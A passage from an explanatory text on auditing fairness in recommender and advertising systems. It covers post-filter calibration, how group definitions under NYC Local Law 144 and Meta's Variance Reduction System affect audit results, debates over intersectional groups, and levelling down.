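Large services usually filter and reorder items in several stages, and predictions that are calibrated at the first stage may not be calibrated at the last. Suppose a model gives each of 100 adverts a 60% probability of being relevant, and 60 of them are. A later filter that uses other information keeps 50 adverts, of which 20 are relevant. The model still predicts 60% for each, but only 40% of the remaining adverts are relevant.

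Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, measured this effect in Microsoft's search adverts, using relevance judgements rather than clicks. The average calibration error rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points when the model produced its scores to between 7.8 and 8.1 points after filtering. Nearly all the increase occurred among adverts with similar scores, so recalibrating the original model could not have fixed it.

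They instead recalibrated the scores on adverts that had passed the filter. In a 20-day live test, this reduced the error at that stage by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system showed fewer adverts, and the click rate rose by 1% and 2% respectively.

These results aren't broken down by user group. But if a filter removes different kinds of items for different groups, scores that were multicalibrated before filtering could be miscalibrated for some groups on the items that remain. An engineer would need to check calibration again after filtering, with even fewer examples per group.

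Even with better scores, a system that ranks items by their individual scores cannot achieve every possible trade-off between usefulness and fairness, as Singh, Kash and Ohannessian showed in *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026). Some of the best trade-offs require choosing the list as a whole.

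## Deciding which groups count and what equality to ask for

Before measuring anything, an auditor has to decide which attributes to use, how finely to divide them, and how large a group must be to be included. These decisions can change the audit's result even when everyone's recommendations stay the same.

Suppose a job service has 8,000 users, and an auditor counts how many get at least one relevant job in their list. The auditor then compares each age band with the best-served one and applies the 0.80 benchmark.

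| Age band | Users | Users with a relevant job | Rate | Ratio to best band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 2,000 | 840 | 42% | 1.00 |
| 30 to 39 | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 0.95 |
| 40 to 49 | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 0.95 |
| 50 to 59 | 1,600 | 608 | 38% | 0.90 |
| 60 and over | 400 | 104 | 26% | 0.62 |

The service fails because of its oldest users. There are 400 of them, so a gap of 16 percentage points is far too large to be chance. But if the auditor merges the two oldest bands, their combined rate is 35.6%, the ratio is 0.85 and the service passes. With only two bands, split at age 40, the ratio rises to 0.92. The service would also pass if the auditor set a minimum group size of 500, because that would exclude the oldest band.

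An auditor may have a good reason to merge bands, because averages over larger groups are less noisy. But someone who sees only the merged result can't tell whether the auditor merged bands to reduce noise or to improve the score, so it is safer to choose the groups before looking at the results.

### New York's rule for hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may use software that substantially helps them choose people for jobs or promotions only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law protects the candidates the software assesses, not users who receive recommendations, but it shows how one regulator chose which groups to consider.

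The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate results for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 intersections. The rule does not require results for age or disability. For each group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The rule sets no minimum for this "impact ratio", but the employer must publish it.

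Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this exception after public comments on an earlier draft. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

The rule's first worked example has 2,571 applicants, and three of the 14 intersectional groups each make up less than 2% of them. One of the three, Native American or Alaska Native women, has an impact ratio of 0.789, the only ratio below 0.80. If the auditor uses the exception to leave out all three, the lowest remaining ratio is 0.806, for Black men. Leaving out small groups can therefore hide a disadvantaged one, but 0.789 is almost no evidence of disadvantage here. The tool selected seven of only 17 women in that group, and selecting one more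 would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups have enough data. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data and the auditor has to include them. On a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people. In the earlier example with 9,000 groups, the largest had 18,000 users, so an auditor could leave out every group. A minimum number of people would make more sense if the aim is to avoid noisy results.

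AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* as enacted on July 5, 2023.

### Meta's system for advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) came out of a lawsuit over housing advertisements on Facebook. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, government lawyers alleged that Meta's algorithms partly relied on protected characteristics to choose who would see housing ads. In a June 2022 settlement, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available, and agreed to build a new system.

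Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the system works. It compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience, meaning the users who match the advertiser's criteria. (It weights eligible users by how many ads they have recently seen.) The difference is

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of ad views|.

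If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men get 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users, which changes the ad's chance of winning the auction. The variance measures who sees the ad, not how useful it is to them.

VRS uses two genders and four racial groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Meta estimates race with BISG, the method based on surnames and postal areas, which normally gives six categories. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the company merged the smallest categories because the system has to measure each ad often, and the noise it adds to protect privacy is a particular problem for small groups. Meta also planned for two age bands, split at 40, but the first version covered only gender and race.

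VRS does not cover intersections. It combines the outputs of one bidding model for gender and another for race, and leaves the bid unchanged if they conflict. The settlement also has separate targets for gender and race, and Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, calculated the two variances separately.

As in the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, an ad shown only to Black men and white women could therefore have zero variance for both gender and race. Meta acknowledges that covering intersections would be even harder than adding more attributes.

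Meta's main targets for the end of 2023 were variance of 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that these two targets apply only to ads with at least 1,000 views. Ads with 300 to 999 views have slightly lower targets, and ads with fewer than 300 have none. Every ad counts equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of all views, so Meta could in principle meet the target for race while ignoring the ads that account for most views, though the researchers don't show that it does.

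Another weakness is that the settlement counts views instead of people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance for gender is zero.

Meta later extended VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues tested VRS with a hair-product ad that they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. Black users made up 60–65% of the ad's audience without VRS, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as an employment or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing ad. VRS apparently had a much weaker effect where there was no legal target, although the test used only one ad and three audiences.

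### Does every intersection count?

New York's 2% exception and Meta's merged categories both give small groups less protection. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on why intersections matter.

On one view, every morally relevant intersection counts, however small. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* takes this approach, holding all intersections of protected attributes to the same standard. Himmelreich and colleagues give perhaps the best argument for it. Their principle of minimal justice is that a fairness standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially groups that already face injustice. A woman who gets useless job recommendations is harmed just as much if few people share her attributes. A group that looks small in the data may also be large in the population, because disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in data.

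It is difficult to decide where to stop adding groups. Meta's paper lists more than 40 characteristics covered by US federal or state laws, including race, disability, firearm ownership and years of driving experience. Forty characteristics with two values each would define about 1.1 trillion groups, over 100 times the world's population. Almost everyone would be alone in a group, so group fairness would become individual fairness. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs a test of moral relevance that rules out most combinations for reasons other than their size.

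A second view is that nobody can test statistically whether a system meets such a demand. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that sampling noise makes the usual fairness metrics meaningless for very small groups. If nobody can tell whether a system meets a requirement, engineers can't follow it and regulators can't enforce it.

But people can be owed fair treatment even when nobody can verify that they get it. Himmelreich and colleagues' optimistic and pessimistic rules, described earlier, apply the same standard to everyone, including people in small groups. They also criticise the definition behind *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, which allows exceptions for a small share of people. In their view, it is inconsistent for a measure to require equality but allow a few people to face severe discrimination. Collecting more data would help with the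 statistics, but they caution that privacy can be a good reason not to.

A third view is that splitting people by attributes misses what intersectionality was about. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, summarise three objections that the philosopher Youjin Kong made in 2022:

- Attributes such as race and gender distract from the real problems, which are racism and sexism.
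- Without an account of oppression, the choice of which attributes to combine is arbitrary.
- Comparing outcomes between groups leaves out parts of fairness that aren't about who gets how much.

The objection about arbitrary choices is the most relevant to an audit because it offers a way to limit the list of groups. Vethman and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly pursued 26,000 families for fraud. People with dual nationality were among the worst affected. Vethman and colleagues also describe how the Dutch welfare system had long disregarded Black single mothers of Surinamese descent. An auditor who knew this history would have had good reason to check nationality and family status, which an audit crossing gender, age and region would have missed.

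The researchers also ask whether a Black woman whom police have racially profiled would care about equal error rates if she had little chance to contest the errors. Similarly, a recommender could give every group equally good lists without letting anyone correct what it has inferred about them.

The best reply is that understanding oppression helps an auditor decide where to look but can't replace measurement. Women over 50 in Peru, for example, might get poor music recommendations because few similar listeners use the service, which an analysis of power could easily miss. Measurement also exposed one of the field's best-known cases, the high error rates of image recognition systems for women with darker skin.

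Vethman and colleagues accept the use of metrics but want engineers to choose them with affected communities and people from other disciplines. They drew their advice from 63 papers and discussed it with 27 people at a workshop, so the study shows what researchers recommend but doesn't show whether following the advice leads to better audits.

The relevant groups also depend on the service. Himmelreich and colleagues note that Hungarian Roma face discrimination in housing and Maghrebi French people in employment, which is a reason to check different groups in a housing recommender than in a job recommender. A sensible approach is to name such groups in advance and check them whatever their size. Auditors can then use the search methods described earlier to look for badly served groups that nobody expected.

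### Equality, a minimum standard or the best worst case

After choosing the groups, an auditor must decide what each group is owed. Suppose a service can keep its current recommender or switch to one of three others. The table shows each group's average NDCG under each option.

| System | Large group (90% of users) | Small group (10%) | Gap | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.290 |
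| P | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Q | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.284 |
| R | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.249 |

P is the best choice under strict equality, although both groups would be better off under any other system. R is the best choice if the aim is to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. If the service sets a minimum of 0.22 for every group, Q and R are both acceptable, and it could choose Q, which has the higher overall average.

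Strict equality doesn't require anyone to decide what quality of service is good enough, and it fits cases where the law requires similar outcomes. But it doesn't measure how well the system serves anyone.

Doing the best for the worst-off group would never favour P over the current system, but it can impose a large loss on other groups for a small gain. In moving from Q to R, the large group loses 0.04 and the small group gains only 0.01. As with worst-group training, the worst-off group may also be a few people whose tastes are almost impossible to predict. Everyone else's recommendations would then depend on tiny improvements for those few people.

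A minimum standard avoids this, because a group's claim ends once its recommendations are good enough. It is also easier to test, since the auditor compares each group with a fixed number instead of another noisy average. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest moving from equality to this kind of standard. However, somebody has to choose the number, and a company would prefer a low one. The current system would already pass a standard of 0.20. Nor can the auditor simply copy a value from another service, because typical NDCG differs so much between films, jobs and music.

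Philosophers also discuss prioritarianism, the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are. It gives extra weight to the small group but still counts losses to the large one. Whether it favours Q or R depends on how large that extra weight is, so somebody has to choose the weight here too.

### Levelling down

System P is an example of levelling down, which means reaching equality by serving some groups worse. It closes the gap of 0.10 by lowering the large group's average from 0.30 to 0.19, and the small group's average also falls slightly. An engineer who looked only at the gap would miss both drops and think P was a complete success.

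*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that fairness methods often level down, making recommendations worse for one group, because it is mathematically convenient. Making them better for another group is harder and can take time, money and new data. The paper finds no good philosophical or legal reason to accept levelling down as a general solution.

Achieving equality by making results worse for the better-served group is easier to defend when people compete for the same thing. If men and women apply for the same flat, showing the advert to fewer men improves the women's chances. But a woman gains nothing when a music service gives men worse songs.

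Imana and colleagues tested Meta's VRS on 36 pairs of ads, switching it on for one ad in each pair. They used six ads, including ones for education and insurance, and spent $20 on each run. VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested racial variance. But the average number of people who saw an ad fell by 9.82%, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Both groups saw the hair-product ad less in four of its six tests.

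The variance result is less certain than it looks because the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience and estimated its make-up from the ads that ran with VRS. Those ads were therefore likely to match the estimate. The fall in reach doesn't depend on this estimate, but each version of an ad had a different audience and may have faced different competition.

Levelling down was also avoidable. When the researchers split an advertiser's budget, they reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. They suggest requiring that the total number of ad views not fall.

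Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Without Leveling Down* that levelling down is hard to notice when there are many groups, because harming the small groups at either extreme hardly changes overall performance.

They propose a measure, α-intersectional fairness, that counts how badly the worst group does as well as how far apart the groups are:

score = α × (1 − worst group's performance) + (1 − α) × relative difference.

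A lower score is meant to be fairer, and α sets how much the worst group's performance matters. The paper compares two classifiers, the second of which is better for both the worst and the best group. Its worked example fits if the relative difference is one minus the ratio of the best group's error to the worst group's error:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and best group's performance | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.95 |
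| Differential fairness, ε | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Worst group's shortfall from 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Relative difference | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Score with α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Score with α = 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Score with α = 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Differential fairness, the measure based on the largest ratio between groups, rates classifier 1 as fairer, although classifier 2 serves both groups better. The new measure ranks classifier 2 as fairer only when α is above 0.81. The researchers recommend 0.5 by default and 0.75 when the worst group's performance matters more, but both values are too low to change the ranking.

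The printed formula also mistakenly leaves out the "one minus", so the relative part is highest when the groups are equal. The reported results seem to contain the same mistake. On one set of face images, the best and worst groups' error rates were 0.08 and 0.36. With α = 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.29, close to the reported 0.31, while the corrected one gives 0.57. The paper's scores are therefore poor evidence about which methods are fair, but the mistake doesn't affect the error rates.

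Those error rates do show that a disparity score can improve while service gets worse. On the face images, a method called FairGrad raised the best group's error rate from 0.08 to 0.14 and the worst group's from 0.36 to 0.39, yet differential fairness improved from 0.36 to 0.34. The changes in the worst group's error and in differential fairness are small enough to be chance, but the best group clearly did worse. The paper's test for levelling down is too broad, because it counts any method that makes either the best or the worst group worse. One method counts because it raised the best group's error from 0.08 to 0.09, even though it lowered the worst group's from 0.36 to 0.34.

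The researchers also tested the effect of combining more attributes. On the face images, the best fairness method improved the worst group's performance over ordinary training by 0.26 with one attribute, but by only 0.03 with four attributes, when just one of the four fairness methods still helped. They attribute the decline to having fewer training examples per group. All their tests were on classification, with at most 63 groups.
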